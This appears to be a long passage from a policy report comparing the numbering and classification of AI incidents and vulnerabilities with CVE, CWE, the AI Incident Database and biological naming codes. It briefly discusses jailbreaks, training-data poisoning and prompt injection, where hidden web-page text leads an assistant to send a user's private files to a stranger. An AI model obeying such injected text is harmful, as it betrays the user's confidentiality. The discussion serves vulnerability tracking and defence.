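The CVE Program also tells authorities what to do when they are unsure. They should issue one number if they can't tell whether two problems are independently fixable, and several if they can't tell whether two products share code. With these defaults, different authorities facing the same uncertainty should arrive at the same count. AI list-keepers could copy this feature without adopting the rest of the method.

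The bad medical advice would be one entry under CVE's method, because the developer would correct it in one place. The method works less well when nobody can say what the fix is, because it is then unclear whether a problem is "independently fixable". For example, a company might reduce false answers by retraining the model, connecting it to a search engine or filtering its output, and retraining could change many other behaviours at the same time.

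AIID counts events, so a new article, lawsuit or official inquiry about a known event becomes another report under the existing incident number. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, there is still one incident. When the same system causes similar harm in a similar way on a separate occasion, the editors can record a "variant" of the original. They may open a new incident instead if a variant would hide differences in who was involved, where it happened or how institutions responded.

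The variant rule is hard to apply to invented court citations, which lawyers have filed many times since Schwartz did. A later filing made with ChatGPT could be a variant of Incident 541 if the editors regard two versions of ChatGPT as the same system. If the court never named the tool, the guide recommends a looser "related incident" link, since nobody can confirm that the system was the same. Two nearly identical filings could therefore be classified differently if only one court named the tool.

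The editors had described these difficulties in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which drew on more than 750 incidents. One of their hardest cases was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of the families' children went into foster care. The editors could not establish exactly when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended. AIID records the whole scandal as Incident 101, but each family's experience could reasonably have been a separate incident.

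AIID has separate entries for some crashes involving the same make of car and driving software. Other reports group many crashes together without the details needed to tell them apart, as with a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The number of entries for road accidents therefore depends on how journalists and investigators wrote up the crashes.

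Some harms can't be divided by victim. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube's recommendations showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the election result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the editors included the incident because of the possible damage to public debate. They admit that such entries are the hardest to compare with others. An analyst learns very little from counting Incident 348 and a car crash as two incidents.

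The current guide deals with several of these problems by convention. Editors date a continuing harm from when it first occurred. A long disinformation campaign can have one entry, and a single episode within it can have another if its date, victim or consequences make it useful to look up separately. Editors are not to create an entry for every post or target. They file studies that report a pattern without identifying particular events under issues. These conventions make the records more consistent, but they also cause AIID's total to understate harms that consist of many small, similar events.

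Better reporting laws would not remove the uncertainty. The 2024 study notes that companies may have lost the relevant logs or never kept them, and that no record can prove what would have happened without the AI system. McGregor told NIST's workshop in May 2026 that each of AIID's 6,173 reports had meant a debate.

McGregor also argued there that a count needs a denominator. His example was self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road, so the number of crashes could still rise. A steward can help readers by stating what is being counted beside every total and by recording the number of people affected in a separate field, so that nobody has to guess it from the number of entries.

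### Security flaws and unsafe behaviour

Security specialists also disagree about whether lists of flaws should include jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a chatbot to give instructions it is supposed to refuse. Some think the user has exploited a vulnerability, while others think the user has only found the model behaving badly.

OpenAI can issue CVE identifiers for its own products, but its CVE assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways to get around its content policies. OpenAI calls these "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and asks people to report them through other channels. The policy doesn't offer a public identifier for anything reported that way.

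OpenAI generally won't reserve identifiers for "server-side issues", meaning flaws on its own computers rather than in software that customers install. This exclusion is less noticeable but may matter as much, because most people use ChatGPT as an online service, so it leaves out a large part of what OpenAI sells. There is a practical argument for it, since customers have nothing to update when OpenAI repairs its own servers. But the policy is narrower than CVE's rules, which recommend an identifier whenever a flaw could cause significant harm, even if customers don't need to act.

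If OpenAI declines to assign a CVE number to a flaw that is already public, a supervising organisation in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the supervisor has another authority issue the number.

The CVE Program has been slow to say how its rules apply to AI. In August 2024 the CVE Board (2024), which approves the rules, heard that an informal group was discussing whether poor output from an AI product could be a vulnerability. The group was also discussing products used outside the field they were trained for, such as a medical model applied to business, and how to identify the affected version of a service that changes daily. The following January it was still drafting a document on the program's position, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October it had a draft playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model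 files. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications built on AI models, not in the models themselves.

The rules in force since 25 August 2026 contain no separate test for AI flaws. They forbid authorities from deciding a case solely on the type of technology, and they name AI and cloud services as examples. The CVE Program had already described this as "an open approach to cloud and AI" in its *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024). An authority can still refuse to assign a number to a problem in a language model if the problem isn't a vulnerability.

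CVE's general rules can support either side on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Their definition of a vulnerability includes conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a model's refusal to help build a weapon looks like such a policy. But under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique normally isn't a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. Safety training and content filters are imperfect in this way. If a case is still unclear after a good-faith effort to decide it, the rules favour issuing a number so that people can refer to the problem.

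*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the chip and software company NVIDIA, gives the most detailed argument for excluding AI models. NVIDIA argues that an identifier is useful when it points to a distinct flaw that somebody can fix. Attackers can trick almost any model they have unrestricted access to, so an identifier for each model would only restate a fact about the whole technology. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application that passes unsafe commands to the database, not in the database itself. It makes a possible exception for models deliberately poisoned during training, because users can find and replace the specific file that was altered.

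NVIDIA publishes AI models, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it also publishes software for running them, and its proposal would result in more identifiers for that kind of software. The argument is strong for weaknesses that all models share, but weaker for a jailbreak that works on one model and not on its competitors. The developer may be able to block such a jailbreak, and customers may want to know about it.

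Cattell, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) give another reason to treat model behaviour separately. A conventional flaw either exists in the code or doesn't, but a claim that a model is biased has to meet a statistical standard, because one bad answer proves little. Many concerns about bias and trustworthiness also fall outside what security teams normally handle. These are reasons to report such flaws through a separate process, not to leave them out of the public record.

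McGregor takes the opposite view from OpenAI on jailbreaks. He told the NIST workshop that it is a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. On this view, what counts as a security incident depends on the developer's own rules. A person who gets past a company's restrictions has defeated a control, which cannot happen when a model has no restrictions.

AI companies themselves sometimes use the security vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, runs a channel for developers to exchange information about risks. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists jailbreaks among the "vulnerabilities & weaknesses" that the channel covers. The same problem can therefore count as a vulnerability when companies discuss it among themselves but fall outside the definition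 when they publish. The Forum also warns against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties, which helps to explain why companies might want to keep their private discussions separate from what they publish.

MITRE is also undecided about what counts as a separate entry in its list of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration. The list has an entry that covers prompt injection, but its guidance says a jailbreak might have a different root cause and need a different entry.

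Published CVE records can't settle the argument. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 1.57% were relevant to AI, most of them traditional software flaws. That agrees with the CVE working group's view that the problems are mostly in applications. But numbering authorities that follow a policy like OpenAI's never create records for jailbreaks, so the list would look much the same even if jailbreaks were common and serious.

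The case for exclusion is strongest for hallucinations, which can do harm without any attack, as in the Schwartz affair. It is weakest for prompt injection. If hidden text in a web page makes an AI assistant send a user's private files to a stranger, that is an ordinary loss of confidentiality, and it shouldn't matter that the attacker used English instead of code. Jailbreaks fall in between. CVE may well be the wrong place for most of them, but they have no obvious alternative at present. AIID treats a jailbreak as an incident only when it leads to harm or nearly does, and a researcher who finds one before then can submit it as an issue or report it privately to the developer.

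## Keeping names stable while classifications change

Maintainers may agree that an entry belongs on a list but disagree about its category, and they will revise their categories as they learn more. Most of the biological naming codes allow for this by regulating only names, not classifications. The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) writes the code for animals. The code's *Preamble* states that the code aims for stable and universal names, and that none of its provisions "restricts the freedom of taxonomic thought or actions".

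A zoologist who decides that two species are really one can publish that opinion without anyone's permission, and colleagues can ignore it. The zoological naming code determines only which name is correct if they are one species and which names are correct if they are two. According to ICZN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the commission doesn't look for misuse, and zoologists follow the rules voluntarily because naming would otherwise be chaotic.

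### How a type works

Zoologists can keep names separate from classification because each name is tied to a type. According to the ICZN's *Introduction*, a species name belongs permanently to a specimen or set of specimens, a genus name to a species, and a family name to a genus. To name a group, a zoologist first decides on scientific grounds which animals are in it, then checks which types it includes. If it includes one, the group takes the name tied to that type. If it includes several, the oldest name normally applies, and if it includes none, the group needs a new name.

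ICZN's *Article 61. Principle of Typification* gives the example of two rosella parrots, *elegans* (named in 1788) and *flaveolus* (1837). Zoologists who put both type specimens in one species call it *Platycercus elegans*, and can still use *flaveolus* for a subspecies within it. If someone later decides that the birds are separate species, *Platycercus flaveolus* comes back into use with its original type specimen, author and date.

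A type doesn't have to be typical. It can be an odd-looking individual or only part of an animal, because it determines which group gets the name but doesn't set the group's boundaries.

The dinosaur *Brontosaurus excelsus* has changed genus twice. Othniel Marsh named it in 1879 from a skeleton found in Wyoming, now specimen YPM 1980 at Yale's Peabody Museum. In 1903 Elmer Riggs judged that *Brontosaurus* and *Apatosaurus* were a single genus, so the species moved to *Apatosaurus*, the older name. In *A specimen-level phylogenetic analysis and taxonomic revision of Diplodocidae (Dinosauria, Sauropoda)*, Tschopp, Mateus and Benson (2015) scored 81 specimens and comparison groups for 477 anatomical features. They used two numerical methods to set the boundaries between genera and concluded that *Brontosaurus* was a separate genus.

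| | 1879 | 1903 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | *Brontosaurus excelsus* Marsh, 1879 | *Apatosaurus excelsus* (Marsh, 1879) | *Brontosaurus excelsus* Marsh, 1879 |
| Genus | *Brontosaurus* | *Apatosaurus* | *Brontosaurus* |
| Second word | *excelsus* | *excelsus* | *excelsus* |
| Type specimen | YPM 1980 | YPM 1980 | YPM 1980 |

The brackets around Marsh's name in the middle column mean that the species has moved out of its original genus. Nobody had to approve either move. A palaeontologist who rejects the 2015 analysis can keep writing *Apatosaurus excelsus*, and colleagues will know which animal is meant.

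But half of the name did change, because the first word of a species name is its genus. A scientific name therefore both identifies and classifies, while the museum's number only identifies. The second word can change too, because a Latin adjective must agree with the gender of the genus name. In the 1990s the ICZN considered fixing the spellings, which would have helped zoologists without Latin and made names easier to search for by computer. It dropped the idea because most commenters saw drawbacks in every version. The maintainers of AI lists don't have two and a half centuries of Latin names to protect, so they can avoid both problems by using numbers.

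A type also becomes less useful if its specimen is lost or confused with another. Tschopp and colleagues note that the type of *Apatosaurus ajax* got mixed up with another skeleton during collection and shipping, and that the type of another species in their study is lost. The ICZN allows zoologists to designate a replacement in some circumstances. It introduced types gradually. The principle entered the rules for genus names only from 1931, and zoologists describing new species have had to name a type explicitly only since 2000. A vocabulary can therefore add fixed reference points like these after people have used it for years.

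### A committee that votes on the classification

Virology is the exception, because the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV) also decides the classification. *Virus taxonomy and the role of the International Committee on Taxonomy* (Siddell, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Anyone can submit a proposal, though most come from more than 120 specialist study groups. Proposals are usually due in May or June. An executive committee reviews them in July or August, and the full membership (about 180 people) decides by simple majority early the following year.

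Proposals to change virus taxonomy rarely fail at the final vote. *Changes to virus taxonomy and the ICTV Statutes* reports that members ratified all 203 proposals put to them in April 2024, adding 3,547 new species. Most of the scrutiny evidently takes place earlier, in the study groups and the executive committee.

The main benefit is having one official answer. Rubella virus was classified for decades in the same family as chikungunya virus, although the two differ in structure, genetic sequence and the way they spread. In 2019 the ICTV moved rubella's genus to a new family, and anyone could look up the current classification. Dinosaurs have no official classification, so a museum curator writing a label for *Brontosaurus* has to choose between experts.

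The drawbacks are a slow process and limited reach. Correcting even a misspelt name can require a new proposal. The official classification also stops at the species, although many important distinctions lie below that level. Simmonds (2024), in *A critique of the use of species and below-species taxonomic terms*, points out that the ICTV therefore has no official category for polioviruses, HIV-1 or the virus that causes COVID-19. Many virologists also still use another system, the Baltimore classification of 1971, which sorts viruses by genome type and how they make messenger RNA from their genome.

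### The change to two-part virus names

In 2021 the ICTV ratified a rule that every virus species must have a two-part name, with the genus first. *Binomial names for virus species* (Siddell and Smith, 2025) traces the idea back almost a century. A 1948 scheme gave two-part names to 248 species, but many virologists rejected it because its groups relied on features such as the host and the symptoms. A 1968 proposal would have added a code to each name. The code for the herpes group, "D/2 : 74/* : S/S : V/O", gave the type and size of the genome, the shape of the particle, the host and the means of spread. A more accurate measurement of the genome would have meant changing the label.

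The ICTV then moved towards two-part names in its fourth report, in 1982, and away from them in its fifth, in 1991. In 1995 it told authors not to italicize species names, and in 2000 it told them to. By then most species had the same name as the virus itself, so only the typeface showed whether an author meant the species or the physical virus. The 2021 rule was partly an attempt to give species names that differ from virus names.

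The committee's specialists in viruses that infect bacteria changed 2,532 species names, according to *Abolishment of morphology-based taxa and change to binomial species names*. For example, "Escherichia virus T4" became *Tequatrovirus T4*. The deadline was 2023, but Siddell and Smith say it took until the February 2025 vote for almost all species to have names in the new format. Databases also had to adopt the new names. INSDC's *NCBI Taxonomy* (2024), a notice from the international collaboration of genetic sequence databases, announced that about 3,000 viruses would gain two-part species names by March or April 2025.

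In return, virologists get a uniform format that other biologists recognise and that shows from the name which species belong together. Uniform names are also easier to generate in bulk, which matters when sequencing turns up thousands of new viruses at a time.

However, the new species names will probably be less stable than the old ones. The tobacco mosaic virus species kept the name "Tobacco mosaic virus" from 1971 until the recent change, even though the ICTV twice renamed the group above it, from "Tobacco mosaic virus group" to "Tobamovirus group" and then to *Tobamovirus*. The species is now called *Tobamovirus tabaci*. Because the first word must match the genus, any future change of genus will also change the species name.

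Simmonds, who sits on the ICTV's executive committee, thinks the new names have increased the confusion they were meant to reduce. He describes telling a workshop about *Hepacivirus hominis*, the species that includes the hepatitis C virus. An experienced virologist took this to be the virus's new scientific name and wondered about abbreviating it to HHV. Under the ICTV's rules, a patient can have *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a bacterium, but can't have *Respirovirus pneumoniae*, because a virus species is an abstract category and can't infect anyone. The patient would instead have human parainfluenza virus 3, a member of that species.

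One conversation is weak evidence of a trend, and Simmonds acknowledges that virologists had been misusing both kinds of name for three decades. But his explanation is persuasive, since people will be tempted to treat a name that looks like a bacterium's as they would a bacterium's name. The practical damage is limited because the ICTV doesn't regulate the everyday names of viruses, so doctors can still write "hepatitis C virus".

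The ICTV votes on its classification and writes the result into every label. An AI steward could adopt one official classification by vote without writing it into every label.

### Numbers and classes in software

A CVE number contains only a year and a serial number, so analysts can classify a flaw long after it receives its number. The phf flaw has been CVE-1999-0067 since the list began, but MITRE did not publish the first version of CWE until 2006. Analysts could then classify the flaw as CWE-78, "OS command injection", in which an attacker's input reaches the operating system as part of a command. A CVE record can cite different CWE entries from different organisations, so they can disagree about the type of flaw without giving it a second CVE number.

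MITRE arranges weaknesses at four main levels of abstraction. In this table each example falls within the one above it.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The broadest kind of mistake | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
| Class | A mistake described without reference to a particular language or technology | CWE-74, injection |
| Base | A mistake specific enough to suggest how to detect or prevent it | CWE-89, SQL injection |
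| Variant | A mistake limited to a particular product, language or technology | CWE-564, SQL injection through Hibernate, a Java database tool |

The levels let an analyst classify a flaw that is new or poorly described. If the analyst can tell from a report that an attacker injected something, but not what, they can choose the class and move to a base entry when more details emerge. MITRE discourages people from using the upper levels when they know enough to be more precise, because a chart that labels most flaws "improper neutralization" isn't useful.

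MITRE also publishes several "views" of the list, which arrange the same entries for different readers. The view for researchers organizes mistakes by their abstract relations, and the one for software developers groups them under familiar topics. SQL injection is listed near different entries in each view, but its identifier is CWE-89 in both. A team that dislikes one arrangement can use another without starting its own list.

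When MITRE withdraws an entry, it marks it as deprecated and leaves the number in place with a note. CWE-443 duplicated another entry, so its page directs readers to CWE-113. CWE-217 conflated several weaknesses, so its page points to both CWE-766 and CWE-767. A program can update old data by replacing every 443 with 113, but a person has to look at each flaw filed under 217 to decide which of the two successors fits.

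In 2024 MITRE added CWE-1426, for software that doesn't properly check what a generative model produces, and CWE-1427, for software that builds prompts from outside input without separating it from the developer's instructions. In 2025 it added CWE-1434, for unsafe settings for running a generative model. MITRE placed CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, under the much older class for command injection. An analyst who had filed a prompt injection flaw under that class in 2023 could therefore make the classification more precise without contradicting it.

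Anyone can propose a CWE entry or a correction. MITRE's staff decide what goes into each release, with advice from outside working groups, one of which deals with AI. This is quicker than the ICTV's annual vote, but it gives more power to one organisation's editors. Their mistakes do limited harm, because the CVE number still points to the right flaw even if the CWE entry beside it is wrong.

### Reclassifying AI incidents

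The AI Incident Database already keeps its incident numbers separate from its taxonomies, so a contributor can revise or withdraw a taxonomy without changing the numbers. The taxonomies' weak point is their incomplete coverage. The database held about 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* appeared. Annotators had applied the harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to 214 of them and the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy to 188.

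Stable numbers matter most when the categories become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a pre-transformer taxonomy that leaves most incidents under "other". Editors who add a category for language models and reclassify old entries should keep the earlier classification beside the new one, with the date and version of each, so that analysts can still calculate trends using the old categories. Categories of harm should need revision less often, because losing money to fraud is the same kind of harm whatever technique the fraudster's software uses.

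Arranging categories in levels, as CWE does, would also help. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a taxonomy can cover every incident without overlaps and still be detailed enough to be informative. That is very difficult with a single layer of categories. With several layers, an editor could file an incident involving a new technique under a broad heading such as "learned model" and narrow it down later, which would keep the "other" category small.

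In *When AI Fails, What Works*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations respond to AI incidents and found that an existing taxonomy left out many of the responses. They started from MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which was derived from 13 published frameworks. They then gathered 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, of which 6,893 described a response. They assigned 23,994 labels to these responses, and 9,629 of the labels (40%) belonged to subcategories they had to add. The frameworks had no categories for lawsuits, compensation or a company's denial that anything was wrong. The exact share is uncertain, because the same AI model, GPT-5-mini, helped to draft the new categories and then sorted the responses into them. But the gap itself is plausible, because people who write frameworks recommend good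 practice and rarely include responses such as denial.

### How far annotators agree

Reclassifying old entries is useful only if two people, or a person and a model, would put the same incident in the same category. There is little published evidence on this. The AI Incident Database's editors report that CSET refined its definitions, examples and procedures over several rounds, which reduced but did not eliminate the differences between annotators. They attribute some of the remaining differences to the annotators' cultural and personal experience. They also single out intangible harm, where it is often hard to know whether any harm occurred. They don't give a figure for how often annotators agreed.

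The evidence on AI models is no stronger. Popchanovska and colleagues had GPT-5-mini choose up to five of 32 labels for each text, and checked 300 randomly selected texts by hand. They revised the prompt until they were satisfied with the results, so the check was not an independent test. Each label's share of the total varied by 1–3% across prompts, which they take as a sign of reasonable stability.

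A label's share of the texts can stay stable across prompts even if the model classifies individual texts inconsistently. With two different prompts, a model could label 40 out of 100 texts "court action" each time without labelling any of the same ones. The labels describe responses to incidents, such as fines, which are probably easier to recognise than the causes of failures.

A better test would have several people classify the same incidents independently and correct the result for chance. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

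κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two annotators each label 90 of 100 incidents as tangible harm and 10 as intangible, they would agree on about 82 by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 88, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which most researchers would consider poor to fair. Without a kappa for each category, a reader can't tell whether a rise in "misinformation", for example, reflects a change in the incidents or a change of annotator.

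Until stewards publish figures like these, they can at least record how each classification was made. GMF's annotators, for example, save the passage of the news report they relied on, give their reasons, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". A later annotator who disagrees can see whether the first one misread the evidence or set the category's boundary differently.

### What could anchor a risk category

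The comparison with biology and software is weakest in what the names refer to. A zoologist can examine a type specimen, and an engineer can install the affected version of a program and reproduce the flaw. But an AI incident is over by the time anyone records it, and a risk category may refer to something that has never happened.

A steward could designate a reference incident for each category, to serve as its type. Suppose the reference for "hallucination" were the invented legal cases in Incident 541. If the steward later split the category into invented sources and other false statements, the category containing Incident 541 would keep the original name and the other would get a new one. People who had cited "hallucination" in a policy would know which category the name referred to. Court cases make good references because their filings and judgments are public and unlikely to disappear.

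This is harder than in zoology, partly because an animal belongs to only one species, while an incident can illustrate several risks at once. The Schwartz affair is an example of both hallucination and a professional relying too heavily on a chatbot. The steward would therefore have to specify which aspect of the incident it means. That requires a written definition, and types were supposed to make written definitions less important.

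AI risk lists also differ from zoology in having no agreed ranks, such as species and genus. IBM's "hallucination" and OWASP's "misinformation" share the example of ChatGPT's invented court cases, but OWASP's category is broader, much as a genus is broader than the species that serves as its type. In zoology, two species names with the same type are automatically synonyms. Without ranks, a shared reference incident isn't enough to tell whether two categories are the same or one contains the other.

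A more basic objection is that a few past cases cannot fix the meaning of a category meant to cover future events. A steward who chose an early chatbot error as the reference for "loss of control" might lead readers to expect more chatbot errors. The objection is partly mistaken, because a type attaches a name to a group and leaves the group's boundaries open. But zoologists can leave boundaries open because they expect evidence about ancestry and breeding to help settle them. No comparable evidence will settle whether a chatbot that misquotes a real judgment belongs in the same category as one that invents a judgment, so someone has to decide.

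Viruses are a closer comparison in this respect. Simmonds describes the criteria for virus species as substantially arbitrary, because viruses don't interbreed and no fixed degree of genetic difference separates one species from another. The ICTV deals with this by requiring an exemplar virus with a nearly complete genome sequence for each new species, and having its members vote on which other viruses belong with it. The exemplar can be a sequence alone, from a virus nobody has isolated, so the reference point for a name doesn't have to be a physical object.

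The nearest equivalent for an AI risk that has not yet caused harm would be a documented test in which a model showed the behaviour. To stay useful, the record would have to include the prompts, the outputs and the exact version of the model, and even then nobody could repeat the test after the developer withdrew that version. Some categories do not have even a test. The ICZN excludes names for hypothetical concepts, giving the Loch Ness Monster as an example, but a list of AI risks with the same rule would omit the catastrophes that many of its readers most want to prevent.

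For categories without incidents, a steward can use a written scenario, dated and kept unchanged. This is a weaker anchor than a physical specimen such as a skeleton, because people can argue about the scenario's wording. CWE takes a middle course by combining each definition with a list of real vulnerabilities. Its entry for OS command injection, for example, cites the phf flaw as the canonical case. An AI steward could likewise list real incidents where they exist and label the remaining categories as hypothetical, so that readers are less likely to find an empty category reassuring.

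## Issuing identifiers through many organisations

An identifier is useful only if people can get one quickly and nobody gives the same one to two things. For CVE's first 17 years, MITRE issued most CVE numbers itself. Since 2016 it has passed much of this work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may issue CVE numbers within an agreed scope. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that there were more than 530 CNAs in August.

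### The first list

Mann and Christey proposed CVE to solve a problem in their own office at MITRE. The security staff used scanners and alarms from several vendors and couldn't tell which findings referred to the same flaw. When they looked up problems with NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, one product had 13 checks, a second vendor's database returned 20 entries and a third returned four, so the staff couldn't tell how many NFS flaws there were.

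Mann and Christey argued against waiting for a good taxonomy before listing flaws. Chemists had a plain list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's table. A list of flaws could likewise start with only a unique name and a description for each entry, because every extra field would give vendors something else to disagree about. Vendors could then match their databases to the common list instead of to one another, so ten databases would need ten sets of matches instead of 45. Mann and Christey also expected that a neutral authority might have to settle conflicts between companies with products to sell.

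They presented the idea at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999. According to the CVE Program's *History*, a working group that later became a 19-member editorial board drew up 321 entries, and the list opened to the public that September. By December 2000, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with it. In 2004 the US Defense Information Systems Agency placed an order for security software that required products to use CVE numbers, which gave vendors a commercial reason to adopt them.

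### How one issuer fell behind

By early 2016 many researchers could not get a CVE number. In *Concerns about CVE coverage shrinking*, a security mailing list discussion, Loden (2016) complained that MITRE had left some requests unresolved for months and was blocking new CNAs. Caudill (2016) objected in the same discussion that MITRE rejected requests for widely used software because its policy did not cover those products.

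The programme was also issuing fewer identifiers. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Launches Pilot for Rapid Assignment of CVEs* reports 6,419 for 2015, down from nearly 8,000 the year before. According to the software security company Black Duck, researchers at the AusCERT conference in Australia blamed a change of leadership at MITRE and a switch to handling requests by email.

Another database, VulnDB, listed 14,914 flaws disclosed in 2015, and 6,356 of them (43%) had no CVE number, according to Black Duck's account of an investigation by the magazine CSO. Black Duck also reported a MITRE spokesperson's reply that databases with different definitions of a vulnerability will have different totals. That is a fair objection to the exact figure, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Neither do MITRE's delays, because the unnumbered flaws included 24 in Apple's software and 33 in Microsoft's, and both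 companies could already issue their own numbers.

In March 2016 Kurt Seifried, a member of the CVE board, launched a rival numbering system. He argued in *Distributed Weakness Filing (DWF) System* (Seifried, 2016) that the people closest to a flaw's discovery should assign its number. Later that month MITRE announced its own remedy, a new type of CVE number with codes for the issuer and its country. Board members protested that MITRE had not consulted them and that the format would break existing tools.

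A number that includes its issuer's code also becomes misleading when companies reorganise. The CVE Program's *2016 News & Events (Archive)* (2016) records that McAfee, previously Intel Security, replaced Intel in December as the issuer of numbers for flaws in McAfee products. Under MITRE's new format, the numbers for older McAfee flaws would have kept Intel's code permanently.

CVE kept its old format and recruited more issuers. It had 22 CNAs in the spring of 2016, published rules for them in November, and had 47 by late December, including Seifried's project. The CVE Program's *CVE Workshop Presentations Fall 2023* (2023) show the growth that followed. In the table, "last resort" refers to the CNAs that handle flaws no other CNA covers. The final column is calculated from their percentage share.

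| Year | Records published | CNAs | Share from last resort | Records from last resort (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6,457 | 24 | 100% | 6,500 |
| 2017 | 14,645 | 78 | 50% | 7,300 |
| 2019 | 17,308 | 106 | 47% | 8,100 |
| 2021 | 20,161 | 209 | 35% | 7,100 |
| 2022 | 25,059 | 263 | 32% | 8,000 |
| 2023 (to mid-November) | 22,980 | 330 | 23% | 5,300 |

The 2016 row lists 24 CNAs, but the programme named 47 that December. The slides also show no records from CNAs that year, although companies such as Adobe were already assigning numbers. MITRE probably still wrote the records for them.

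From 2017 to 2022, the issuers of last resort published between about 7,000 and 8,100 records a year. The 185 CNAs that joined in those years therefore did little to reduce the central workload, but they handled nearly all of the growth. The central office of a similar system would probably stay busy after delegating.

### Scopes, roots and the last resort

Each CNA has a scope, which states which flaws it may number. A vendor's scope is usually its own products. The software company Puppet's scope, for example, is "Puppet issues only". Coordinators such as South Korea's KrCERT/CC deal with flaws in other organisations' products, and research companies such as Rapid7 number flaws their staff discover.

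These scopes can overlap, for example when a Rapid7 researcher finds a flaw in a Puppet product. CVE's rules give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, normally the supplier, the first chance to assign an identifier. Suppliers know their own code best, though this also lets them rule on their own mistakes.

A root recruits, trains and supervises CNAs within a scope such as a country or an industry. Japan's JPCERT/CC, for example, is a root for Japanese organisations. A top-level root answers directly to the CVE Board. MITRE is one, and so is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that sponsors the programme. CNAs that disagree about whose scope covers a flaw can take the question to their root.

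The CNA of last resort covers products that no other CNA covers, including those whose makers have gone out of business or never joined the programme. Without it, some flaws would get no number because of who made the product.

When a CNA leaves, the CVE programme takes back the numbers the CNA had reserved but not used and marks them as rejected, so that nobody can reissue one that might already appear in a private email or a draft advisory. The CVE Board agreed in August 2026 to write down this existing practice.

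### From a report to a published record

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made file can take control of a small open-source PDF reader. The researcher must first find the right issuer. If the project isn't a CNA, its security policy may name one, and maintainers who keep their code on GitHub can ask GitHub for a number. Otherwise the request goes to the CNA of last resort. A researcher who asks two CNAs may end up with two numbers for one flaw.

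The CNA then uses the counting rules described earlier to decide whether the problem is a vulnerability and how many numbers it needs. If it accepts the request, it reserves a number. CNAs have been able to draw numbers automatically from a central service since December 2020.

Vendors can apply even a correctly issued number to the wrong flaw. In 2014 the network equipment company F5 had a weakness in how its products encrypted traffic, and CVE-2014-8730 covered only F5's products. The entry included a note that other vendors with similar flaws should get their own numbers. IBM, Cisco and HP cited F5's number anyway, according to Black Duck. A customer without F5 equipment who looked up the number could reasonably have ignored the warning.

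While the number is reserved, the researcher and the PDF reader's maintainers can use it in private messages and agree on a date to publish. If the maintainers never reply, the researcher must either publish before there is a fix, which helps attackers, or wait while users remain exposed without knowing it.

Next the CNA writes the record, which should identify the product, the affected versions and the type of weakness. *CVE DQAF*, a method the CVE Program is developing for judging the quality of records, distinguishes several ways a field can fail. The weakness type, for example, might be missing, wrong, or too vague, such as "memory error" when the analyst knew that the software wrote past the end of a buffer. A program can easily detect a missing type, but detecting a wrong one takes someone who understands the flaw.

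Finally, the CNA publishes the record. Since October 2022 it has been able to do so without a manual review, which removed a queue but also a check by someone outside the CNA. By 2023 the programme was updating its public copy of the list about every 15 minutes, so an error can spread to other companies' tools within the hour. Anyone who objects to the record then has to ask for a correction or open a dispute.

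The year in a CVE number does not reliably show a flaw's age. VulnCheck, a security company and CNA, explains that many of its numbers beginning "CVE-2025" refer to older flaws that had never received a number. The disclosure date in the record is a better basis for studying trends.

### The surge of 2026

VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE entries between January and 13 November 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

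Forecasters kept underestimating the total. In February FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected about 50,000 entries for the year. By April Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). A September forecast of 96,000 was still too low. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026).

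Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total has doubled, that means about twice as many exploited flaws. Google's much narrower count of exploited flaws also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

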